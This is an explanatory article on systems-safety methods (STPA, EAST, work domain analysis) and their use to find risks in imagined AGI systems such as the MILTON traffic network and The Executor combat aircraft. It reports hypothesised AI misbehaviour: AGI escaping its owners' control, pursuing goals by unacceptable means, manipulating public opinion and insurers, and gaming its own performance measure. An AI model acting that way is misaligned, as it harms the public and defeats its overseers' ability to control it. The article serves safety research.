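# Systems-theoretic and work-domain methods for identifying risks from advanced AI before deployment

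## Systems safety: why accidents happen when no part has failed

Systems safety is the branch of engineering that treats an accident as the product of a whole system: the machines, their operators, the organisations that employ those operators and the rules they work under. Its methods help analysts find dangers before a system goes into service. Three of these methods are now used to study advanced AI: work domain analysis, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Since 2022 researchers have applied them to imagined systems run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Since 2024 they have also applied them to how companies build and deploy existing AI.

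All this work is based on the claim that a system can kill people even when every part does what its designers specified.

### Losses, hazards and emergent properties

A sociotechnical system, such as an airport or a hospital ward, consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London developed the idea to improve working life (Carayon, Hancock and colleagues, 2015, *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety*). They held that designers should fit the social and technical sides to each other instead of perfecting each alone.

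Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her colleague John Thomas define two further terms in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The distinction matters because designers control only some of the conditions that lead to a loss. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind, and may not be able to choose the distance to the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is the hazard, even if the wind carries the material away from everyone. A cracked pipe is only a possible cause of the hazard.

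An emergent property appears only when the parts of a system interact. Safety is emergent, unlike weight, which can be found by adding up the weights of the parts. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental firm in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the disabled cars blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived. Neither the device nor the ferry had a fault that an inspector could have found.

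### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of them died. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), aircraft landing earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. The pilots therefore flew about 20 knots faster than normal, which Lufthansa's manual allowed. But the wind had shifted as a storm front crossed the airfield, and at touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, but the pilots did not act on it, and the tower was passing on wind data that it had received late.

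The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels touched down nine seconds and 755 metres later. The pilots tried to brake during those nine seconds but could not.

The reason was the aircraft's logic. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing to destroy its lift. On this aircraft they would extend only if each main leg of the landing gear was bearing at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, needed weight on both legs. Leveson and Thomas explain that the software locks the reversers in the air because a pilot could open them there by mistake, which would be dangerous. At Warsaw the lock stayed on for nine seconds while the aircraft was on the ground,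 and the crew could not override it. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, began working about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and struck an earth bank 90 metres beyond. The commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres more to stop.

The commission found the aircraft serviceable. The sensors correctly registered too little weight on the left leg, and the software responded as designed. The hazard, an aircraft on the ground that cannot brake, arose from the combination of a rule against braking in the air and a normal crosswind technique. The manual added to the hazard by permitting extra speed without giving a way to calculate the longer landing distance required.

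The case is an imperfect example because three of the four main tyres had worn treads, which may have helped them slide on the wet surface. The commission also named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the crew could still have abandoned the landing, and treated the braking logic and the gap in the manual as influences on what the crew did. It nonetheless addressed recommendations to the airline, the manufacturer and the Polish aviation authorities, and none of these recommendations concerned a broken part.

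### What a search for failed parts finds, and what it misses

Engineers were looking for hazards long before Warsaw, and several of their methods are still widely used. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components. For each one, the analyst asks how it could fail, what the failure would do to the rest of the system and, often, how likely the failure is.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top, such as a tank bursting, and works down through "and" and "or" branches to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the analyst knows the probability of each failure, they can use the tree to calculate a probability for the top event.

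HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is common in the chemical industry. A team goes through the design section by section and asks what a deviation such as "no flow" or "more pressure" would cause.

An FMEA for the Warsaw aircraft would have listed a stuck weight sensor and a jammed spoiler as failures, but not a sensor that worked correctly. Someone building a fault tree under "aircraft cannot brake after landing" might have reached the locked spoilers, but only by entering the software's correct operation as if it were a failure, and nothing in the method prompts an analyst to do that.

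Leveson and Thomas trace the gap to the methods' shared assumption that an analyst can take a system apart, study the pieces and put the results back together. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, are not in feedback loops and interact in ways that the analyst can examine one pair at a time. Putting probabilities on failures also requires that they happen at random with a describable frequency. Valves fail in roughly this way, but software and people do not. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson observes that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in its surroundings.

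That paper's main case is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, where the protection devices worked as designed. An automatic protection system shut a line to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure burst the reactor.

The older methods work well within their range. Thomas's MIT thesis credits them with reducing accidents caused by component failures, and Leveson calls HAZOP "very powerful" because it looks at deviations as well as failures. Leveson also describes a test that Jamal and colleagues published in 2022, on a fertiliser plant where a HAZOP team had reviewed one unit before it opened. The team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to cut off the supply of seal gas when another part of the plant tripped, and that omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson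 and Thomas promote a rival method, so their praise of the older ones deserves more weight than their criticism. Even so, experienced people had studied the plant closely and overlooked an interaction between two of its parts.

Older accident models do account for management. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, point out that the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in successive barriers line up, includes poor training and inadequate resources among the holes. But the model is a straight chain from cause to effect, so it cannot represent feedback loops. In Wong and Pawlicki's example of such a loop, frontline staff act unsafely partly because their department's managers wrote a flawed procedure, and the procedure is flawed partly because staff under-report unsafe acts of that kind.

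### Drift towards the limits of safe performance

The danger at Warsaw built up in minutes, but in other accidents it builds up over years, through changes that nobody would call a decision to be less safe. Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave the standard account of how this happens.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond them, the firm goes out of business, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower cost and workers look for less effort, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety edge. People try small changes from day to day and keep the ones that save time or money, so the normal way of working shifts.

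Layers of protection can hide this movement. If a plant has several defences against the same accident, a breach of one has no visible effect because the others still hold. People then have little reason to repair it, and the defences decay together. Adding another layer may not help much. Wong and Pawlicki describe a radiotherapy clinic where a second physicist checks each treatment plan. If the clinic is too busy, both physicists are under the same time pressure and can miss the same item.

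Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Ship designers, harbour planners, cargo and passenger managers, schedulers and the crew had each adapted to cost and time pressures within their own department, and none of them could see how much the others had already reduced the safety margin. Rasmussen concludes that preventing the final error would probably only have delayed the accident, because some other ordinary variation would have triggered it.

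Rasmussen proposes making the edge of safe operation visible to the people who work near it. He prefers this to stricter rules, which do little because people at work almost never follow rules to the letter; civil servants can even strike by doing so. He also prefers it to wider safety margins, which tend to disappear as people adapt to them. He treats risk management as a control problem that runs from government through regulators and companies to the physical work, with instructions passing down and information coming back up. Leveson later built a theory of accidents on the same idea.

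His evidence comes largely from reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which cannot show how many organisations faced the same pressures and avoided an accident. The account is therefore a poor basis for predicting that any given company will have an accident, but it does justify asking what a few years of commercial pressure will do to any safeguard.

Rasmussen's work overlaps with human factors and ergonomics, the field from which work domain analysis and EAST come. The International Ergonomics Association's definition, which heads the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF E*, describes a discipline that studies how humans interact with the other elements of a system and uses the results to improve well-being and performance. This approach changes how an investigator treats human error. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University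 of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a halt, so pilots kept pressing while they waited to feel it. The best response was to fix the software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

### A system with no past to study

The investigators at Warsaw had flight recorders, wreckage, weather logs and the airline's manuals. At Graz, somebody could watch the pilots. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) warned in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* that risk management can no longer rely on responses to past accidents where conditions change quickly. AGI is an extreme case because it has no accident record, no operators to observe or interview, and no finished design to examine. Incidents with present AI systems offer some guidance, but nobody knows how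 much of it applies to a system with wider abilities and a different role in the organisation around it.

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviews journal articles on the subject. A search of three databases in August 2020 yielded 136 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, and adding five articles from the reference lists of those that remained, the researchers had 16. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of modelling, two assessed existing standards and laws, and one was a survey.

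McLean and colleagues sorted the risks in these articles into six categories:

- AGI that removes itself from the control of its owners or managers
- AGI that receives or develops unsafe goals
- the development of unsafe AGI, especially in a race to be first
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management, because present risk and legal processes are not up to the task
- existential risks, meaning dangers to humanity as a whole

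By the definitions above, the list mixes several categories. Existential risk is a loss. Unsafe goals and inadequate management are possible causes, and the race to be first is the kind of pressure Rasmussen described. Only AGI outside its owners' control is close to a hazard, and even then an analyst would need to know what the AGI was running and who was supposed to be in charge of it. Only three of the 16 articles specified what their AGI did.

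That omission is the review's most useful finding. McLean and colleagues note that most formal risk methods need a description of the tasks and goals involved, and that the newest ones also need a description of the surrounding system. Without these descriptions an analyst has nothing to analyse, which helps explain why they found so few formal analyses. The small total is less informative because the review excluded conference papers, preprints and books, where much of the writing on AI risk appears, and stops in mid-2020.

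All three methods begin with a map of the system, so anyone applying them to AGI must first write the description that the other 13 articles lacked. The methods differ in what the map includes and in what the analyst then imagines going wrong.

| Method | What the analyst maps | What the analyst supposes goes wrong | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis, with its "broken nodes" risk method | What the system is for and what it needs to achieve that, from overall purposes down to physical objects | A purpose, function or object on the map fails | A list of risks, each tied to the element that failed |
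| EAST, with its "broken links" risk method | Linked networks of tasks, agents and information | Information does not pass along a link | A list of risks, each tied to the link that broke |
| STPA, based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP | Who or what directs each process, and what feedback comes back | A command is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration | Unsafe commands, accounts of how each could come about, and requirements to prevent them |

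## Describing an AI system that has not been built

Designers of aircraft, spacecraft and control rooms often have to work out how people will use equipment that does not exist yet. Researchers call this the envisioned world problem. An envisioned world is a description of a future system, detailed enough for analysts to study in advance. Analysts use it in place of the wreckage, logs and interviews of an accident investigation, so a mistake in it affects every later step of the analysis.

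### Rehearsing a future air traffic system

In the 1990s aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes, heights and speeds. Air traffic controllers would stop directing each aircraft and would step in only when something went wrong. No such system was running, so nobody could watch a controller do the new job. Dekker and Woods studied it anyway. They explained in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) that a finished design would have given them firmer results, but that the later results come, the less designers can change.

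Dekker and Woods also proposed judging studies of an envisioned world by whether the test poses problems that the future system will really face and whether the people solving them have real expertise. They argue that these criteria matter more than how closely the simulator resembles the real equipment, which is a common standard in studies of existing systems.

In their own study, they took the rules of the future system from a 1995 proposal for "free flight" and mocked up pages from the handbooks that controllers would use. They then wrote "future incidents" around problems that can occur in any era of air traffic, such as thunderstorms, loss of cabin pressure or radio failure. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers helped to choose the incidents but took no part in the tests. The participants were four other controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot with 32 years' experience, who sat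 together in front of a static radar picture and talked through what they would do.

In one session, an aircraft lost its radio and its altitude reporting just after it began to climb, near a stream of rush-hour traffic. One controller wanted to take every incoming aircraft under direct control. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble". They considered taking over only the leading aircraft, then only sending out a warning, and found a problem with each. Eventually one asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

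Dekker and Woods concluded that the job itself created a dilemma. Controllers who step in early have too little evidence to justify restricting traffic, but if they wait for the evidence, they have too little time to act on it. Dekker and Woods doubt that training would remove the dilemma, and they argue that an automatic alarm would only shift it to whoever decides how early the alarm should go off. The exercise cannot show how often controllers would fail, because it involved only a few people discussing a still picture without a time limit, but it did expose a serious weakness in a job that did not yet exist.

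### From Prometheus to The Executor

The first human factors work on AGI had much less detail to work with. *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2019 article in The Conversation by Paul Salmon, Peter Hancock and Tony Carden, describes a hypothetical AGI that is given the task of preventing HIV and decides to kill everyone who carries the virus. The example specifies almost nothing except the AGI's goal. It includes no health ministry, staff or means of killing anyone, so an analyst cannot ask who might have noticed or stopped the AGI.

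In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, the same three researchers then used a more detailed story (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021). Their example was Prometheus, a fictional AGI that a team inside a company builds in secret in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. They asked what each of fifteen categories of human factors methods could contribute to designing such a system, and concluded that all of them could contribute something, though some would need extending. The paper was about the methods, and Prometheus served mainly as a common example for assessing them.

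Salmon, a professor at the University of the Sunshine Coast, went on to lead a project on managing the risks of AGI, funded by the Australian Research Council. He names the project's two envisioned worlds in *Paul Matthew Salmon*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from AI. One is MILTON, which manages road transport, and the other is The Executor, an uncrewed combat aircraft system based on AGI.

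The Executor appeared in print first, in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), which examined it with the broken nodes method. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) described applying three methods to an AGI combat aircraft, and *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) combined broken nodes with broken links. The 2022 paper traces the most critical risks more to an AGI that sacrifices other values to its goals or becomes too intelligent for people to manage than to one that flies or fights badly. The second risk comes directly from the system's description, so an analyst who specified the same aircraft with software that could not become too intelligent to manage would not have found it.

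### How the researchers specified MILTON

McLean, King and colleagues (2023) developed the envisioned world of MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, in three online workshops for *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*. At the first, they discussed which road transport jobs an AGI could take over from people. At the second and third, they arranged the answers in an abstraction hierarchy, the five-level map that work domain analysis produces.

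They began with the system's goals, since an analyst cannot call anything a risk without knowing what the system is meant to achieve. They then asked which people, machines and infrastructure it would need. This led them to consider the AI technology it might use, the legal and ethical demands it would have to meet on privacy, human rights and fairness, and whether the public would trust it. When a possible side effect came up in discussion, they noted it for the risk analysis.

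| Feature | MILTON |
|---|---|
| Date | About 2050, as a first roll-out |
| Territory | The roads of one Australian state |
| Owner | Government, which also controls it |
| Traffic | Fully autonomous vehicles alongside semi-autonomous and conventional ones |
| What it directs | Other AI agents, including autonomous vehicles, road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance systems |
| How it reaches people | Apps, radio, news and social media, and interfaces inside vehicles |
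| Human oversight | A management team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists |
| Safety goal | Fewer crashes, injuries and deaths |
| Efficiency goal | Less congestion, shorter journeys and better freight movement |
| Environmental goal | Lower emissions and less air pollution |
| Economic goal | A cheaper transport system that supports growth |

The team started from an existing STAMP control structure, a diagram of who controls what on today's Australian roads. This helped them include insurers, vehicle maintainers and a federal road regulator in MILTON's world, which they could easily have forgotten if they had thought only about the technology. But analysts who start from the present may also carry today's institutions into a period when they no longer exist or do something else. For example, MILTON still deals with local council officers in 2050.

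Six of the eight authors then met in person for two days and turned the description into EAST networks. The other two reviewed the networks, and the six revised them until they agreed, but nobody outside the team checked the result.

McLean and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that they have long experience of road safety research and that there were no experts to ask, since nobody was developing an AGI to manage roads. The second argument is weak. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's study had never worked under free flight either, but they knew how pilots behave when a radio fails. Police officers and traffic control staff could have contributed the same kind of knowledge to the analysis of MILTON.

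### Which conclusions depend on the description

Government ownership shapes several of the findings. McLean and colleagues report that managing public relations would be one of MILTON's critical tasks, partly because a distrustful public might get the system removed. An elected government has good reason to worry about public distrust, but a company with a long contract might worry less. The company would also want a profit, which is not among MILTON's four goals, so the commercial pressure that Rasmussen saw acting on managers could become part of the AGI's own goals.

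MILTON is also the only AGI in its world. By 2050, freight firms, insurers and car makers might each have one. Two such systems could do what their owners wanted and still cause harm by interacting, as the ferries and the anti-theft devices did in Washington state. McLean and colleagues chose to examine only MILTON's own interactions with others, and they accept that this left some risks unexamined. Salmon wrote in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* (2025) that researchers in general had done little work on how different AI systems interact.

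MILTON's purposes concern only roads, but its abilities extend well beyond them, and the study's more alarming suggestions depend on that mismatch. McLean and colleagues suggest, for instance, that MILTON might run a social media campaign against human drivers or influence insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. Software that could only set signals and suggest routes could do neither. Readers who doubt that a government would put such a versatile system in charge of traffic can discount those possibilities and still take seriously the simpler finding that MILTON would manage safety badly if it did not receive crash data.

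The analysis's omission of the dangers of connecting MILTON to the internet, including cyber-attacks, is harder to defend, because MILTON would communicate with the public through apps and social media. McLean and colleagues explain that they were studying what happens when information does not arrive, not how it travels. That is a reasonable limit for one method, but it means a low count of security risks in their results is not evidence that MILTON would be secure.

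The specification is similarly incomplete on human oversight. It names the professions in the management team but gives no rule for when the team should overrule MILTON. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's experiment failed at this same decision. A team that watches an entire state's traffic through summaries prepared by the system it supervises would probably find it at least as hard. Working through a future incident with real traffic staff, such as MILTON starting to close roads without explanation, would test the arrangement better than further discussion.

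Finally, the description covers only a first roll-out in 2050, so it cannot show how work changes gradually. A transport department could instead hand over one job at a time, starting with signal timing, and its staff would adapt to each change before the next. They might lose the skill or the habit of checking, which is the slow movement towards the edge of safe work that Rasmussen described.

Aviation already offers an example of piecemeal adoption, with AI agents (programs that carry out a task with little human direction) taking on one task while the surrounding system stays largely as it was. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory technology generates flight paths agentic AI* describes a test in which agents planned a flight from an airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles and back, avoiding no-fly zones and staying within altitude limits. In October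 2025 the team moved to a programme, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, that aims to have agents generate new aircraft routes.

### The date of 2050

McLean and colleagues chose 2050 to fit estimates that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. The estimates they cited came from papers published in 2011 and 2016 and were already old when the MILTON study appeared. The project's web page, the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, gives arrival by 2050 as the consensus.

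If AGI arrived well before 2040, a MILTON in 2050 would still be possible, because it could take years of legislation, purchasing and vehicle replacement to put an AGI in charge of a state's roads. But McLean and colleagues expect road authorities to adopt AGI quickly once it exists, because road crashes kill about 1.35 million people a year. On that view, a road authority would probably be using such a system long before 2050.

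The order of events in MILTON's scenario looks more doubtful than the date. In the scenario, a government introduces an AGI for one purpose and assigns a dedicated team to oversee it. So far, companies have built general-purpose agents, and customers have put them to work in many fields at once. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) describes agents that pursue complex goals and interact with each other under minimal human supervision. A road authority might well rent such agents from a company that also supplies its insurers and freight operators. That would change MILTON's owner, the number of AI systems on the map and what they can do.

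Parts of The Executor's world already exist too. According to the OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), the drone in the test could operate autonomously and had targeting capabilities, while a human made the decision to fire. The drone was not an AGI, and one test reveals little about how such aircraft would behave in a war. But some people have now supervised an armed autonomous aircraft, and analysts could ask them what they would need to see before overruling it.

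These studies have aged quickly as predictions of how AGI will enter the world. Their more modest findings have lasted better, because a road manager without crash data will struggle regardless of the year or who owns it. If AGI arrives sooner than the researchers assumed, the original argument for envisioned worlds grows stronger, because designers have less time to act on a warning. Analysts can also write better descriptions now that AI agents are in use. They can recruit people who supervise these agents, or start from what AI companies publish about the systems they run, and need to imagine only what is still missing.

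## Work domain analysis: what follows when a purpose or function fails

Work domain analysis maps how MILTON's owner, vehicles and goals depend on each other, which a description of MILTON can leave out. An analyst can then suppose that one item has failed and follow the links to see what else the failure would harm.

The map is based on Jens Rasmussen's studies in the 1970s of how people reason at work. He found that workers switched between thinking about what their equipment was for and about its physical parts, depending on the task. Kim Vicente's 1999 book *Cognitive Work Analysis* made the map the first of five stages in a broader study of work. The later stages cover people's tasks, their strategies, how they divide the work and the skills they need.

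Rasmussen and Vicente explained the theory at length but gave only "hints" about how to do an analysis. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) sets out a fuller procedure for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. The organisation had already used Vicente's framework to compare competing designs for an early warning aircraft.

### Mapping the work without listing the tasks

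Task analysis, a more familiar approach, records what people do. Naikar and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a house. An observer may note that the residents come in through the front door, but miss the day they forget their keys and climb through a window. A plan of the doors, windows and chimney covers both cases, as well as entrances nobody has tried yet. Rasmussen and Vicente wanted this breadth because computers were taking over routine work, leaving people to deal with events the designers had not foreseen.

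Nobody can watch MILTON at work, so a list of its tasks would be mostly guesswork. But a government would have to decide MILTON's purpose, and which cameras and signs it could use, before switching it on. The map also doesn't specify who does each job, so analysts can draw it before anyone has divided the work between the AGI and its human staff. Researchers also use this feature when they reorganise existing workplaces. For example, *With Crisis Comes Opportunity* maps the football department of an Australian Football League club without tying the description to particular people or events.

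The map assumes that a system's purposes stay the same across situations. This is why Naikar and colleagues prefer the word "purposes" to "goals". A household's goals change between cleaning the bathroom and entertaining friends, but it needs shelter throughout. An AGI that could rewrite its own goals would undermine that assumption, because an analyst can map the purposes a government gives MILTON but cannot be sure MILTON will keep them.

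### The five levels of the abstraction hierarchy

The map has five levels, with purposes at the top and physical objects at the bottom. Rasmussen developed them for process plants and factories, then tested them on hospitals and libraries. Vicente saw no reason to expect the same five levels in every kind of work, but most analysts have kept them.

The MILTON column below is an illustration based on the system McLean and colleagues described, and does not come from the hierarchy they built. The household column uses entries from Naikar and colleagues' example.

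| Level | What it contains | A household | MILTON (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Why the system exists, and the limits that the outside world places on it | Well-being | Fewer crashes, injuries and deaths |
| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress and for dividing up resources | Chores take less than a set number of hours a week | Crashes per million kilometres travelled |
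| Purpose-related functions | The general jobs that the system has to do | Housework | Managing hazards on the road |
| Object-related processes | What the physical objects can and cannot do | Cleaning | Detecting stopped vehicles |
| Physical objects | The things available | Dishwasher | Roadside cameras |

Each item links upwards to the reason it is there and downwards to the means by which the system achieves it. For example, MILTON detects stopped vehicles in order to manage hazards, and it uses cameras to detect them.

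The second level is the hardest to grasp because it seems to repeat the first. *Supporting Decision-Making About Patient Mobility in the Intensive Care Unit* frames it as the question of how we know that the unit is achieving its purposes. In a military example, Naikar and colleagues place obeying the international laws of war at the top level, as a limit on what the system may do, and "minimise collateral damage" at the second, as a way to judge whether the system is complying.

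To build the map, analysts collect particular cases and ask how and why about each. A resident who boils pasta may explain that it is quick and that it takes a pot and a stove. The analyst files boiling pasta under the general function of cooking, time under the measures, and the pot and stove under objects. Each level should describe the whole system in different terms. Beginners often put "cooking" on one level and "boiling pasta" on the next, which only adds detail. The links connect means to ends and do not represent steps in a procedure. In Vicente's example, the map includes a fireplace as a means of getting warm but leaves out the actions of going down to the basement and lighting the fire.

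Most items have several links in each direction. A household can cook with a stove, an oven or a microwave, so it can manage without one of them. It may also use a single telephone line for both calls and the internet, so one fault stops both. *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, which maps an elite netball organisation, notes that the means on a lower level may be alternatives or may work in combination. This matters for risk analysis because a system can survive the loss of one alternative but may not survive the loss of one part of a combination. A fault tree marks the difference with "or" and "and" branches, but an abstraction hierarchy can use the same kind of line for both, so the analyst has to work out which it is.

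### Following a failure through MILTON's map

Suppose thick fog stops MILTON from detecting stopped vehicles. The cameras work, but the fog shortens their range. One level up, MILTON can no longer manage hazards this way, so the analyst looks for other links to the same function. Connected vehicles might report that they have stopped, and drivers might phone the police. That may be enough on a busy motorway, but on a country road where most cars are old, a stopped car might go unreported until another car hits it.

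The effect then reaches the measure, as crashes per million kilometres rise, and finally the purpose, which is to have fewer crashes. If MILTON also relies on the cameras to count minor crashes, the fog would hide some of the crashes it helped to cause, and MILTON's figures would look best when its performance was worst. An analyst can find this second problem by noticing that one process links to two items above it.

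Fog also brings two of MILTON's purposes into conflict. MILTON could slow all traffic whenever the cameras could not see the road, which would protect people but lengthen journeys. The map shows this conflict but not how much delay is worth accepting, so somebody has to decide that and write it into the measures.

A failure near the top of the map, by contrast, changes what the system uses everything else for. If Naikar and colleagues' household decides to save $100 a week instead of $50, the residents may stop eating out, although the kitchen has not changed. MILTON's measure could similarly change from crashes per kilometre to total crashes. Every camera and sign would work as before, but MILTON could now improve its score by discouraging people from travelling. McLean and colleagues go further, suggesting that a more advanced MILTON might recommend eliminating the road transport system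 because of the deaths, costs and emissions it causes.

Analysts can be more confident about some links than others. Naikar and colleagues distinguish between constraints that come from the laws of nature and those that come from rules, values and intentions. Physics largely determines what follows from a closed valve in a chemical plant, but the effect of a warning sign on a road depends much more on whether drivers trust it, so an analyst who traces a failure through that link has to predict how people will behave.

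### From railway crossings to broken nodes

The broken nodes method makes this kind of tracing a systematic search, treating each item on the map as a node. In *Pathways to Failure?*, Salmon, Lenne and colleagues tried an early version, not yet under that name, on Australian railway level crossings. Trains and road vehicles had collided at these crossings 695 times between 2000 and 2009, killing 97 people.

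The researchers mapped a typical crossing with active warnings such as flashing lights, bells and boom gates. They had plenty of evidence to draw on, including on-road studies of drivers, interviews with road users and train drivers, surveys, and a workshop with designers, engineers and regulators. One experienced analyst then carried out the search:

1. Find the functions whose failure could cause a collision, above all keeping road users and trains apart.
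2. Look for other functions that could bring about that failure, such as alerting road users to a train.
3. Follow the links down to the processes and objects involved.
4. Consider each way in which those processes and objects could fail or be absent.
5. Enter each pathway in a table, and rate its probability and its seriousness as low, medium or high.

In one of the resulting pathways, the track operator cannot afford proper maintenance, so the flashing lights fail. Nobody is monitoring the crossing's performance, so the operator does not find out, and a driver who has had no warning crosses in front of a train. The analyst rated this pathway medium in probability and high in seriousness. A failure mode and effects analysis would have listed the broken lights, but because it starts from a list of components, it would not have identified the budget shortfall or the missing monitoring.

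In another pathway, the lights work, but the driver does not notice them and the crossing has no boom gates. Salmon and colleagues compare a similar pathway with the 2007 disaster at Kerang, in Victoria, where a truck driver apparently unaware of an approaching passenger train kept driving towards the crossing. Eleven train passengers died in the crash. The match is weak evidence that the method can predict accidents, because Salmon had already studied the Kerang crash. The researchers called the work "highly exploratory" and recommended comparing the method's predictions with later accidents.

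The crossing study starts from one unwanted outcome and works down, whereas a broken nodes analysis supposes that each node in the abstraction hierarchy fails in turn. The analyst needs a finished hierarchy and the system description behind it. The analyst then asks what would happen if an object were missing or did not work, if nobody performed a function, or if nobody upheld a value. The record should include the node, how it fails, which linked nodes are affected and the resulting risk. In the fog example, it would name the detection of stopped vehicles as the failed node and list hazard management and the crash count as affected.

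Other people then need to review the record, because it depends so much on one person's imagination. In the broken links analysis of MILTON, which concerned missing information, one researcher identified the risks and a second checked them. The two discussed any disagreements before the other authors reviewed the results. A broken nodes analysis needs at least as much checking, preferably by someone who did not help draw the map.

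Analysing one node at a time keeps the work manageable but leaves out most combinations of failures. A map with 100 nodes has 100 single failures, 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The railway pathway that began with a lack of money needed several things to go wrong together. Analysts can find such cases by following links that look important, but they will not have checked every combination.

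### What the method found in The Executor

The main published test of the broken nodes method on advanced AI used the Executor, the imagined uncrewed combat aircraft system run by an AGI. When Salmon and colleagues applied the method on its own in 2022, the risks they judged most critical came from an AGI that sacrificed other values to its goals or became too intelligent to manage, rather than from poor performance.

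The military example from Naikar and colleagues helps explain the finding about values. If the aircraft destroys its target by a method that also kills many civilians, it achieves one of its purposes and would pass a test that measured only whether it hit targets. But on the map, it has failed to "minimise collateral damage" and to obey the laws of war. An analyst who works through the values as well as the equipment has to consider this case, whereas one who looked only for malfunctions could easily overlook it, since the harm comes from something that works very well. *Pathways to Failure?* had already noted that harm can arise from functions a system achieves as well as from those it does not.

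The 2024 study by Salmon and colleagues added the broken links method and sorted the risks into five categories:

- **Sub-optimal performance:** the system does its job badly.
- **Goal alignment:** the AGI's goals, or its ways of pursuing them, conflict with what people want.
- **Super-intelligence:** the AGI becomes too capable for people to manage.
- **Over-control:** a term with no settled meaning in discussions of AI. It could describe an AGI that takes too many decisions away from people, or people who restrict an AGI so tightly that it cannot do its job.
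- **Enfeeblement:** a term that usually means people losing skills or independence because a machine does their work.

According to Salmon and colleagues, conventional safety management has never encountered goal alignment or super-intelligence risks. Safety managers in the armed forces are used to equipment that has no aims of its own and that some group of people understands. If a missile misses, engineers can compare its performance with the specification and correct the fault. This does not work if the aircraft meets its specification by unacceptable means, or if nobody can follow its reasoning well enough to say what went wrong.

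The claim of novelty is more convincing for super-intelligence than for goal alignment. Managers have long dealt with staff and contractors who meet one target by sacrificing others, and Rasmussen's work on cost pressure describes whole organisations doing so. The new element with an AGI would be a machine that finds its own ways to do this, perhaps faster than a supervisor could notice.

Whether a risk is new is also a poor guide to how much work remains. Salmon and colleagues think that existing defence design processes can deal with most of the sub-optimal performance risks. They call for new safeguards against the other four categories, including over-control and enfeeblement, although they do not describe those two as new. Their proposed safeguards apply to the developers, the AGI and the wider system around it.

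Read and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the most serious risks in 2023, using three methods. This agreement adds little support, because the same eight researchers wrote all three combat aircraft papers and the MILTON study. They had also read widely about AGI before they began. The 2021 review led by McLean, which Salmon also worked on, had already listed unsafe goals and escape from human control among the risks in the literature. A team that knows about these risks is likely to think of them when it reaches the relevant node.

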